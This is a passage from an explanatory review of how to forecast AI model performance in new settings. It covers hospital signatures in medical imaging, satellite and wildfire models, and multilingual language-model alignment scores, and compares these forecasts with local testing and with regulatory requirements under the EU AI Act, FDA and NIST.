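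For chest X-rays, the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data matters as much as the hospital signature. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from two hospitals and tested it in Indiana. It did almost as well there as at the training hospitals when pneumonia was equally common at both, but far worse there when nearly all the training cases came from one of them. A hospital signature is therefore a risk mainly when the diagnosis varies with the hospital in the training data, which a developer can check from patient records without examining the model.

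Developers can also weaken the signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that further training of ten pathology models raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks. In the PathoROB study, correcting the stain colours and adjusting the representations also helped but did not remove the losses between centres. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found some foundation models encouragingly robust in a controlled test on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

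### Ranking models or testing for a known shortcut

A transferability score needs labelled images from the new hospital. The test for a hospital signature needs images from at least two other centres, labelled with both the diagnosis and the centre, so a developer can run it before the new hospital is known. The circuit measure that did well on the Camelyon17 tumour images needs the new hospital's images but not their labels.

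A LogME ranking of seventh out of ten doesn't show a hospital what to change. By contrast, a developer whose model has a margin of −0.44 between centres can balance the training data, vary the staining or choose another model, then repeat the measurement to see whether the change worked.

On the published evidence, the signature test is the more reliable of the two, but the comparison is not fair. Its correlations come from 20 models that vary very widely in how strongly they encode the centre. LogME also looked good on surgical videos until the researchers removed the extreme models. Nobody in these studies removed the extremes from the margin's ranking or ran both kinds of test on the same models and hospitals.

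A model with a good margin may still not be useful. DINOv2-B has a better margin than most of the weaker pathology models but recognises tumours less accurately than any of the 20. A hospital would need to check both margin and accuracy, and could do so with two simple classifiers on the same representations, one for the diagnosis and one for the centre.

The signature test finds only what someone has labelled. Grisi and colleagues labelled by centre, which combines the effects of the scanner, the stain and the laboratory's methods, so a poor margin does not show which of these the model has learned. If every centre in the test used the same scanner, the test could not reveal that the model would fail on a different scanner.

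## Satellite imagery and rare languages

A new hospital scanner changes how an X-ray looks, but a satellite can record light that no photograph contains. A colour photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The European Sentinel-2 satellites measure 13 bands, including near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly. A common index of plant health, NDVI, compares near-infrared with red:

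NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Suppose two fields have the same colour, and each reflects 10% of red light. One reflects 50% of near-infrared light and the other 20%, so their vegetation indices (NDVI) are 0.67 and 0.33. A network trained on photographs has no input for near-infrared, so it computes the same representation for both fields. No probe of that representation could tell the fields apart, and fine-tuning the network on colour images would not change this. The network also cannot detect differences that appear only in radar, or changes over a growing season if it takes one image at a time.

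Other changes affect features that such a network could represent. At 10 metres per pixel, a house covers only a pixel or two, so the image doesn't show its outline. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) lists seasons, regions, cloud cover and ageing sensors as further causes of shift, and notes that global models often do much worse in regions with little data, such as sub-Saharan Africa.

### Benchmarks across regions and sensors

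FMoW, part of the 2021 WILDS collection of benchmarks whose test data differ from their training data, tests classifiers on satellite images from other regions and later years. Its colour images show 62 kinds of building and land use. Miller and colleagues found a near-perfect relation on this benchmark between accuracy on earlier images and accuracy on later ones.

Rankings became less predictable when newer benchmarks added more sensors and tasks. GEO-Bench appeared in 2023, followed by *PANGAEA* (2024). According to *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), a review, the PANGAEA results showed that large models pre-trained on satellite data do not consistently beat ordinary supervised ones.

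*GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann et al., 2025) groups datasets by what they require, such as fine resolution or extra spectral bands. Models pre-trained on everyday photographs did best on high-resolution tasks, while models pre-trained on satellite data did better on tasks where the extra bands matter, as in agriculture and disaster response. Someone choosing a model can apply this rule without measuring any model's representations.

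No single model was best on every task. *OlmoEarth* (2025) compared its model with 12 others, and it came first on 15 of 24 tasks with frozen features and on 19 of 29 after fine-tuning.

Some benchmarks cannot separate good models from poor ones. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) measures how much a benchmark rewards pre-training. It uses Sorkhei and colleagues' measure of the gain over random starting weights, but divides by the pre-trained network's score above chance. If a pre-trained network reaches 98% on a ten-class task and an untrained one learns to reach 96%, the gain is 2/88, or about 0.02. The study kept only five benchmarks for its main analysis because the others showed too little benefit from pre-training. Fang and colleagues had already found the same problem with EuroSAT, where nearly every network scored almost perfectly.

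Published results are also hard to combine into a reference ranking. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of 152 papers, points out that some papers report accuracy on small image patches, while others report the quality of a finished map.

### Wildfires in a new region

A benchmark average does not show how well a model will work in another region. *When local gains fail to transfer* (Stark, Sopasakis and Hall, 2026) tested this with TESSERA and AlphaEarth, two products that provide a ready-made representation of every 10-metre square of land for each year. The researchers took the representations from the year before a wildfire and trained linear probes to distinguish land that later burned from nearby land that did not. For comparison, they trained probes on summaries of three simple indices, including NDVI.

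The table gives two AUROCs for each of four fires from 2023. The first is for a probe trained on other parts of the same fire, and the second is for a probe trained on the other three fires.

| Fire | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Simple indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes, Greece | 0.825 / 0.595 | 0.746 / 0.606 | 0.681 / 0.632 |
| Evros, Greece | 0.853 / 0.674 | 0.850 / 0.681 | 0.742 / 0.718 |
| Cáceres, Spain | 0.824 / 0.697 | 0.851 / 0.746 | 0.750 / 0.662 |
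| Tenerife, Spain | 0.958 / 0.793 | 0.969 / 0.793 | 0.887 / 0.831 |

Someone relying on the first figures would always have chosen either product over the simple indices. In a new region, that choice would have given better results only at Cáceres. At Rhodes and Tenerife, the differences in the second figures could be due to chance.

The representations might have lacked a feature needed in the new region, or the probe might have learned a rule that did not apply there. To find out which, Stark and colleagues trained new probes on a few labelled blocks of land, each five kilometres wide, from the target fire. With eight blocks, TESSERA already beat the indices at every fire, by 0.04 to 0.12. Adding 59,000 labelled pixels from the other fires made the TESSERA probe worse. The useful features were present, but each fire needed its own weighting of them. The weights learned at one fire and those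 learned at the other three pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.22 for TESSERA.

Some of the loss came from the probes rather than the change of region. When the researchers penalised the probes' large weights much more heavily, TESSERA's average in new regions rose from 0.69 to 0.73, about level with the indices.

They also trained a probe on a 2023 fire near Athens and applied it to a 2024 fire 12 kilometres away. TESSERA reached 0.772, against 0.812 for a probe trained on the 2024 fire itself. They conclude that one mapped fire in a region can be used to forecast later ones there, but that a model trained elsewhere cannot be used in a region without a mapped fire. Their results support the second claim only weakly, because TESSERA probes trained on the four distant fires together reached 0.765, and the simple indices trained on those same fires reached 0.772.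 TESSERA lost 0.29 in the reverse direction, from the 2024 fire to the 2023 one.

### Forecasting where a satellite model will fail

Few studies have tried to rank Earth-observation models using their representations. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) examined location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a representation. Encoders whose representations varied in more directions did better on five tasks, but within the small networks trained for each task, performance was better when representations varied in fewer directions. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) adapts similar measures, including RankMe, to satellite models. Neither approach has been tested as a way to choose a model for a new region.

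The evidence is better for a related forecast, how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in a new country. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on each of 25 countries in the FMoW dataset and tested each one on the others. It measured the loss relative to the accuracy of a classifier trained in the target country, so if the local classifier gets 50% right and the one from another country gets 40%, the loss is 20%.

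To forecast the loss, they calculated a version of the earth mover's distance between the two countries' data, using image features, a location encoder called GeoCLIP, or both. The image features came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same kind of network they then fine-tuned. The table shows the size of the rank correlation between distance and loss, with results for Flickr photographs from different countries for comparison.

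| Distance based on | Satellite images | Flickr photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Location encoder | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Kilometres on the map | 0.24 | 0.42 |

On satellite images, coordinates alone gave a better forecast than the network's own features. GeoCLIP, which encoded the coordinates, had learned to match coordinates with geotagged photographs, so it probably captures climate, buildings and other differences between countries. A user can apply it before collecting any images. But the best satellite forecast explained only 41% of the variance in the losses. GeoCLIP also gives every candidate model the same value, so it can't help a user choose between models, though it can help them decide where to use one.

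Satellite representations encode location, much as pathology models encode the hospital. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) compared distances between representations with distances on the ground. The rank correlation was 0.75 for AlphaEarth and about 0.4 for TESSERA, against 0.29 for the raw Sentinel-2 pixels. A classifier trained on several regions could use this information as a shortcut. However, AlphaEarth lost slightly less performance than TESSERA in the wildfire test, despite its stronger location signal.

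*SHRUG-FM* (2025) measures how unfamiliar a single image is to the model. It groups the pre-training images into clusters, then divides the new image's distance from the nearest cluster centre by the average distance of that cluster's images from the centre. If those images lie 2 units from the centre on average, a new image 6 units away scores 3. As with other domain distances, an image with a high score may still be easy to classify.

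### Tokens and training text

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list built mostly from common text. "Hello" is usually one token. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three characters, but computers store each as three bytes, so a tokeniser with no Amharic entries may need nine tokens. None of the nine means anything by itself, and the model has to learn to combine them.

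A model needs text to learn what a language's words mean. English makes up 86.2% of FineWeb, a large public training collection, according to *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026). Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Swahili together make up less than 4%, and thousands of languages have far less text than these four. If a model was trained on hardly any text in a language, it makes little sense to search for a particular missing feature, because the model has not learned what most of the words mean.

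The amount of text available is a strong predictor of performance. In *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025) tested three model families in 204 languages and found that a language's overall level of resources predicted performance better than its share of the training text alone. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) used eight facts about each language to predict whether a model's accuracy would be high, medium or low. Of these facts, resources mattered most and language family least. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the forecasts scored 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for a Llama model and 0.40 for a Gemma model.

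### Forecasts from facts about the language

A developer with no training data in a rare language can train a model on another language and hope that the skill carries over. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank to choose that other language. It uses two kinds of information:

- The data features include the size of each dataset, the variety of its vocabulary and the overlap between vocabularies. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two vocabulary sizes, so two lists of 1,000 words that share 200 score 0.1.
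- The language distances cover geography, family tree, grammar and sounds, and come from a public database.

The researchers trained models on many pairs of languages, recorded the results and fitted a set of decision trees to predict which source languages would do best. They then tested the trees on languages withheld from the fitting. Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the best sources are ranked in the top three. Swapping the best and second-best sources gives 87. A list that starts with the third-best source and contains no other top-ten source gets 17.

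| Task | Best single feature | Data features | Language distances | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 29.2 | 53.7 | 32.6 | 51.1 |
| Linking names to an encyclopedia | 50.9 | 17.0 | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 15.7 | 26.5 | 16.6 | 28.9 |
| Parsing sentences | 52.3 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 65.0 |

Combining features clearly helped. The best single feature was vocabulary overlap for translation and parsing, the language family tree for linking names, and geography for tagging. Even with all the features, the tagging forecasts often missed the best sources.

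*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on ten tasks with two older multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5. It measured how much performance a user loses by following the forecast. If the best source language would score 60 and the chosen one scores 45, the loss is 25%.

Always choosing English was sometimes the best policy and sometimes one of the worst. With XLM-R, it lost 13% on one topic-classification test, where decision trees like LangRank's lost 25%, but it lost 45% on another, where the trees lost 10%. Its average loss was also 20 to 32 points higher for languages with few resources than for those with many, a gap that disappeared with the trees. But the trees need earlier results for the same task in other languages. Without those results, a plain average of six language distances was the more dependable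 choice.

### MEXA: comparing a sentence with its English translation

Most large language models learn mainly from English, and several studies suggest that their middle layers represent other languages in a form close to English. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, reasoned that a model should work well in a language if it represents a sentence in that language much as it represents the English translation. Their method needs about 100 translated sentences and no test questions:

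1. Run each sentence and its English translation through the model.
2. At every layer, average the representations of a sentence's tokens, with more weight on later tokens because they carry information from earlier ones.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every sentence in the language and every English sentence.
4. Count how often a sentence and its own translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language.
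5. Average the resulting share over the layers.

Here is one layer's result for three Swahili sentences. The true translations lie on the diagonal.

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | **0.80** | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.75 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.85** |

The first and third sentences pass because 0.80 and 0.85 are the highest values in their rows and columns. The second fails because it is closer to the third English sentence (0.75) than to its own translation (0.70). The score for this layer is 2/3. With 100 sentences, random similarities would give a score of 0.05 or more about once in 6,000 tries.

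MEXA compares similarities because their absolute size can mislead. Some models place all sentences in a language close to all English sentences, regardless of meaning. For one Gemma model, the average similarity between translations correlated at 0.77 with reading-comprehension accuracy across 116 languages, while MEXA's scores correlated at 0.93.

Kargaran and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between MEXA and accuracy was 0.93 with sentences from FLORES-200, a carefully translated collection, and 0.88 with Bible verses. To forecast accuracy, a user multiplies the MEXA score by the model's accuracy in English, then converts this adjusted score to an accuracy with a linear formula. With four answer options, the ideal formula is 0.25 + 0.75 × the adjusted score. A model with 88% accuracy in English and a MEXA score of 0.5 would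 have a forecast accuracy of 58%. The lines the researchers fitted to one Llama model were somewhat flatter than the ideal line, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The FLORES result may be slightly too favourable. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) warns that the FLORES sentences used to measure alignment come from the same kind of text as some of the tests. Alignment measured on Bible text avoids this problem, and its correlation with performance on the affected reading test was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for FLORES.

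Al Ali and colleagues compared 27 versions of such scores on 44 languages and six newer models. For each model, the best version's correlation with performance was between 0.68 and 0.97 on topic classification and between 0.70 and 0.97 on reading comprehension. Choosing the best of 27 after seeing the results makes these figures optimistic. The highest correlations came from Ministral-3, and its extremely bad performance in one language, Amharic, may have raised them. For the two Gemma models, the best correlations were 0.68 to 0.85.

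For translation between two languages, each language's similarity to English usually predicted quality better than their similarity to each other, except in a small set of closely related pairs. A score based only on the tokeniser was generally a much weaker predictor, but users can calculate it for models whose internal representations are not public.

### Internal and external forecasts on the same languages

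A high MEXA score could simply mean that a language has plenty of training text, which a user could learn without examining the model's internals. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) combines internal and external predictors in one statistical model, using data from seven language models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages.

External facts explained most of the average differences between languages. Script, language family, level of resources and distances from English accounted for 79% of that variation on tests of knowledge and understanding, and 92% on tests of reasoning. These estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 57% to 93% and 73% to 99% respectively. The external facts also relate only to how hard a language is for these models on average, so they cannot be used to tell which of two models handles it better.

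Internal similarity to English, which can differ between models for the same language, remained the strongest single predictor when the external facts were included. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with accuracy 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. This is some of the clearest evidence in any field that internal measurements add to what a user could already know. The average effect of splitting words into more tokens was not distinguishable from zero, although on reasoning the effect varied by about 6 points between models.

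Uppadhyay and colleagues also fitted decision trees to all the predictors and tested them on languages left out of the fitting. The forecasts came within about 4 points of the true accuracy on understanding and 7 points on reasoning. Accuracy typically differs by 8 to 9 points between languages, so the reasoning forecasts were rough.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) likewise reports that internal alignment between two languages correlated much more strongly with transfer between them than linguistic similarity did. Ng and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested NNRank, which chooses a source language by comparing the representations of Bible verses. Over 18 combinations of task and model, the average loss was 18.1% for NNRank, 17.5% for the plain average of language distances and 12.5% for the trained decision trees. NNRank did worst on languages with few resources.

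That comparison put the internal method at a disadvantage because its representations came from a third model, mBERT, rather than from XLM-R or mT5. The comparison therefore tested whether one model's internals can guide the use of another. The decision trees could also learn from results on the same task, which NNRank did not have.

Alignment may predict performance without causing it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) trained a small model to represent Hungarian sentences more like their translations, and the model's average score in Hungarian fell slightly, from 37.4 to 36.9. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that similarity scores are not enough to predict performance in encoder models, an older design that reads a whole text at once. Training for alignment changed these models in ways that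 were often useful for classifying sentences but often had to be undone for tagging individual words. A MEXA-style score may therefore be a poor guide for tasks that depend on single words.

### Features specific to one language

A similarity score shows that a model handles a language badly, but not what the model lacks. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for units that are active mainly in one language, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many, mostly in the middle and later layers. Using these units to identify a text's language worked about as well as using fastText, a standard tool. Changing the units affected the model's performance and the language of its output.

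Other work suggests that middle and late layers have different roles. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that representations in the middle layers were shared across languages, and that a small set of features in the last layers turned them into a particular language. Changing those features could switch the output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders and interventions to study how models select an output language.

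These studies describe how models process languages, and their interventions show that the features affect model behaviour. They do not forecast accuracy in an untested language. A unit that recognises Swahili is also weak evidence that the model can follow a medical question in Swahili.

Individual neurons have been more useful for forecasting. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) makes a MEXA-style comparison using the activity of a model's neurons instead of its representations. Its scores correlated more strongly on average with three multilingual benchmarks than MEXA's did. Like MEXA, the method gives one score per language and does not show which feature is missing.

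### Languages without a test

Researchers can check these forecasts only in languages that have a test, and the tests that cover the most languages measure the simplest skills. The table shows how many languages Ng and colleagues could use for five of their tasks.

| Task | Languages | With few resources |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a Bible verse (Taxi1500) | 762 | 726 |
| Topic of a sentence (SIB-200) | 185 | 136 |
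| Parts of speech | 147 | 100 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 15 | 1 |
| Answering questions (XQuAD) | 12 | 0 |

Belebele, the reading test used to check MEXA, is unusually broad, with 122 language variants. The other two tests in that study cover only 31 to 33 languages besides English, and both are machine translations, which are least reliable for rare languages.

The Bible collection that Kargaran and colleagues assembled covers 1,401 combinations of language and script, but only 101 overlap with the Belebele test. For the other 1,300, a user can calculate a MEXA score but cannot check it against Belebele results. The correlation of 0.88 comes from better-documented languages and may not hold for the rest. Bible translations can also use old spelling, so a low score may partly reflect the text rather than how well the model handles the modern language.

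Thousands of other languages are missing from the Bible collection. Databases of language distances cover more than 4,000 languages, so for many of the missing ones a distance is the only forecast available. A few dozen questions written and checked by fluent speakers would give more direct evidence about a particular use than any of these scores.

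## Use in risk assessment before deployment

A hospital that can label some of its own scans can test a model on them directly, so a forecast is useful only if it could change what the hospital does. A forecast of poor performance might lead the hospital to try a different product, label more images from one scanner, limit the model to certain kinds of scan or delay deployment.

### What regulators ask for

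The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications. Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, a provider might require 95% confidence that a model catches at least 85% of true cases.

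The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Providers must also look for gaps in the data. Under *Article 15*, they must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

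None of the three articles requires an analysis of the model's internals. Such an analysis could help a provider identify risks or gaps in the data, but it would not replace the tests. Those tests may not cover the buyer's setting. For example, a product intended for hospitals across Europe needs data that represent those hospitals as a group, but the data may not include any scans from the hospital that buys it.

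The requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for products under certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Most systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

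Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify medical devices in Europe, points out that the Act's requirements still apply directly to devices. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would free devices from the high-risk requirements but keep the Commission's power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what manufacturers should submit about devices that use AI and includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of guidance it intends to publish if resources allow.

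FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final, covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model, such as retraining, and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Both documents contain recommendations, so neither requires a manufacturer to analyse a model's internals.

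The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and companion playbook. In the playbook, NIST recommends measuring performance before deployment in conditions similar to those of use, and documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. It warns that tests on fixed datasets can predict impacts only from an approximation of real use.

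Measure 2.9, which covers explaining and validating the model, is the part of the framework closest to internal analysis. A study of the model's features could contribute to that explanation, but it would not meet the separate recommendation to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment.

### What a local test costs

If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly:

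*p* ± 1.96 · √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 400 labelled cases and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 4 percentage points either way. The formula assumes the cases are independent, so the true margin is wider if several scans come from the same patient.

A clinic usually also needs to know the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects. Only patients who have the disease can be used to measure sensitivity, so measuring it gets more expensive as the disease gets rarer. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

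| Positive cases | Margin | Images needed if 30% are positive | Images needed if 5% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | about 80 | 500 |
| 100 | ±6 points | about 330 | 2,000 |
| 400 | ±3 points | about 1,330 | 8,000 |

Suppose a hospital requires evidence that a model's sensitivity is at least 85%. If the model catches 90 of 100 positive cases, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 84%, which is too low. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval starts at about 86%, which meets the requirement. But at 5% prevalence, the hospital has to go through about 4,000 images to find 200 positive cases. One of the hospitals in Basar and colleagues' study had 14 cases of consolidation, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points at the same sensitivity.

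These margins can be used to work out how many labelled images would measure performance as accurately as a forecast does. MOVAL, which needs no labels from the new domain, had an average error of 3.1 points when forecasting accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a random sample of about 110 labelled images has the same average error. For sensitivity, the share of true cases the model catches, MOVAL's average error was 15.8 points. A sample of just seven positive cases would do at least as well, whatever the true sensitivity. At 5% prevalence, finding seven positive cases takes about 140 images.

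By this measure, the forecast was worth between 100 and 150 labels. That saving is useful to a hospital with no labels, but small for one that plans to label 2,000 images anyway. The comparison is rough because MOVAL's figures come from skin images and everyday photographs.

A transferability score doesn't reduce the number of labels a hospital needs, because calculating the score also requires labels. With 500 labelled X-rays, the hospital can measure a finished product's accuracy directly, to within about 3.5 points if the accuracy is 80%. The score is useful when the candidate networks need fine-tuning first, because it saves computing time. Without the score, the hospital could fine-tune each network five times, each time on 400 of the X-rays, and test it on the other 100, so that every image is used for testing once.

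Testing two models on the same images also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 400 images, model A alone is right on 30 and model B alone is right on 14. A leads by 16 images, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference is probably real. If the hospital had tested the models on separate sets of 400 images, the margin of error would have been between 5 and 6 points, and the same lead could have been due to chance.

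A local test has limits too. If a new scanner produces 2% of a hospital's images, a random sample of 400 will include only about eight from that scanner, which is enough to reveal only a gross failure. The test also measures the model's performance only at the time of testing, and it doesn't show why errors occur.

### Choosing what to test

A buyer can use a forecast to choose which models to test locally. The evidence for this use should come from models similar in size and quality to the buyer's candidates, in several domains similar to the buyer's. It should also show that users lose less performance by following the forecast than a simple rule, such as choosing the model with the best published score.

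False reassurance at this stage can lead a hospital to choose a model that misses more cases than the best one it discarded. If the chosen model catches 88% of cases and the discarded one would have caught 92%, a hospital with 500 true cases a year misses 20 more. The local test can't reveal this loss, because nobody runs it on the discarded model. Transferability scores on medical images can change from one small sample to the next, so a hospital with few labels should keep a longer shortlist.

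Forecasts can also help decide where to collect test data. Suppose 10% of a hospital's X-rays come from a new portable scanner, the hospital can afford 400 labels, and the model is right 80% of the time on every scanner. A random sample would include about 40 portable images, which gives a margin of error of 12 points for that scanner. If a domain distance shows that the portable images are unusual, the hospital can label 200 of them and 200 of the others. The margin for the portable scanner then falls below 6 points, while the margin for the hospital as a whole rises from 4 points to 5.

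The hospital could have identified the portable scanner from its equipment records. The distance is worth using only if it finds groups with high error rates that the records would miss, or shows which of many recorded groups to test first. Researchers could check this on hospitals where they already have labels, by comparing how many errors each method finds with the same number of labels.

The distance can be small for a group on which the model fails, because a small shift can cause many errors. If the hospital labels few images from such a group, those errors barely affect the average. The hospital can limit the risk of missing them by labeling a minimum number of images from every scanner and every large patient group.

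### Raising an alarm

Assessors can also treat a bad forecast as a reason to stop or look more closely, without treating a good one as permission to go ahead. NIST's playbook recommends a similar precaution once a system is in use, with alerts when new inputs or predictions differ from those in pre-deployment tests. It also suggests having people review unexpected data and warning users when outputs may be unreliable.

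When an alarm based on a model's internal features goes off, the chance that the deployment would fail depends on how often deployments fail in general. For example, if 10 of 100 planned deployments would fail, and the alarm goes off for 70% of those and 20% of the rest, it will go off 25 times, and 18 of those will be false alarms.

| | Would fail | Would work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 18 | 25 |
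| No alarm | 3 | 72 | 75 |

Only 7 of the 25 alarms, or 28%, are right, so an alarm is a good reason to run a larger local test but not to reject the model outright. When there is no alarm, the risk of failure falls from 10% to 4%. If hospitals skipped the local test whenever there was no alarm, three failing models would go into use.

Estimating those rates requires data from many deployments, not just many images from one hospital. If an alarm caught 14 of 20 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 50% to 90%. The Camelyon17 results for the circuit measure cover only two new hospitals. Even a well-validated alarm will miss some failures if it is based on unlabelled data, because the same images can have different correct labels.

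### Checking for a known shortcut

A test for a known shortcut can point to a specific remedy, but a model may not rely on a shortcut that is available to it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In popular datasets for this task, models could often find the right answer from only one of the two sentences. But later work found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use that shortcut, even though their training data contained it.

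Validation should include an intervention. A hospital worried that a model relies on the metal token in its X-rays could cover the token in a few hundred images and check whether the model's pneumonia probabilities change. To support a forecast, researchers would also need to show that models that respond strongly to the token lose more accuracy at hospitals that use a different token.

Passing the token test rules out only one shortcut. The model may still use another sign of which hospital an image came from, such as the way the hospital's scanners process images. If the hospital does no further testing, the error would appear only when the link between that sign and the disease changes, and by then the model may be in routine use.

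### Whether interpretation is a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue more broadly for looking inside models, because two models with equal test results may work differently, one by a sound method and the other by a brittle rule. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks are a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation can count as evaluation if it meets three standards:

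- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong.
- It is reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on other kinds of input.
- It is predictive, so that it states in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

The claim that "the model looks at the lungs" meets none of these three requirements as it stands. A more specific claim could meet all three, such as "covering the metal token will change fewer than 1% of this model's pneumonia predictions, both at this hospital and at the next one." A hospital could check that claim in an afternoon.

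A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that experts have defined, then bases its answer on those properties alone. In a study of osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, the model's answers improved significantly when experts corrected the predicted properties. With this design, a clinician can see which property the model got wrong. But experts have to define and label the properties first, and Lee and colleagues note that the properties do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets for the same task.

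In another example of how an interpretation can go wrong, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The Spanish word for doctor has to be masculine or feminine, and the model uses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

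The two readings fit the training data equally well, so only new sentences, such as one about a man with another job, can show which is correct. Interpretation therefore still requires data from outside the source domain, but it may reduce the amount, since a few well-chosen sentences can answer a question that would otherwise need a large test set.

Lee and colleagues themselves make much of the case against relying on current methods. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three of their standards, which are that a method be reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. They conclude that sparse autoencoders are not reproducible, that attention patterns meet none of the standards, and that probes are reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive.

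Features found inside a model may be an unreliable guide to how it will behave in a new domain. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can seem to control the same behaviour. In one language model, researchers found a feature linked to refusing requests when the model processed chat text, but the feature did not carry over to web text. A hospital that checks a feature only on the developer's images could be misled in the same way.

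Some of the evidence does not support so harsh a verdict on attention. In the bracket experiment, attention patterns helped to predict how models would behave on new strings, although some of the heads that predicted this behaviour did not help to cause it. How strictly to apply the three standards depends on the purpose. A forecast used for a shortlist only has to predict well, even if nobody knows why it works, but a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know which component causes the fault.

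A local test on 400 cases also has a known margin of error, while a claim about a model's mechanism usually doesn't. A hospital that buys a closed product often can't inspect the model's internal representations, so it would depend on an analysis by the supplier, who has an interest in a good result.

A supplier could make its analysis easier to check by predicting, before the hospital's local test, which scanners or patient groups the model will do worst on. The hospital needs labels for that test anyway, so checking the prediction would take little extra work. If suppliers and hospitals published these comparisons, including those where the prediction was wrong, they would build up the record of many deployments needed to validate an alarm.
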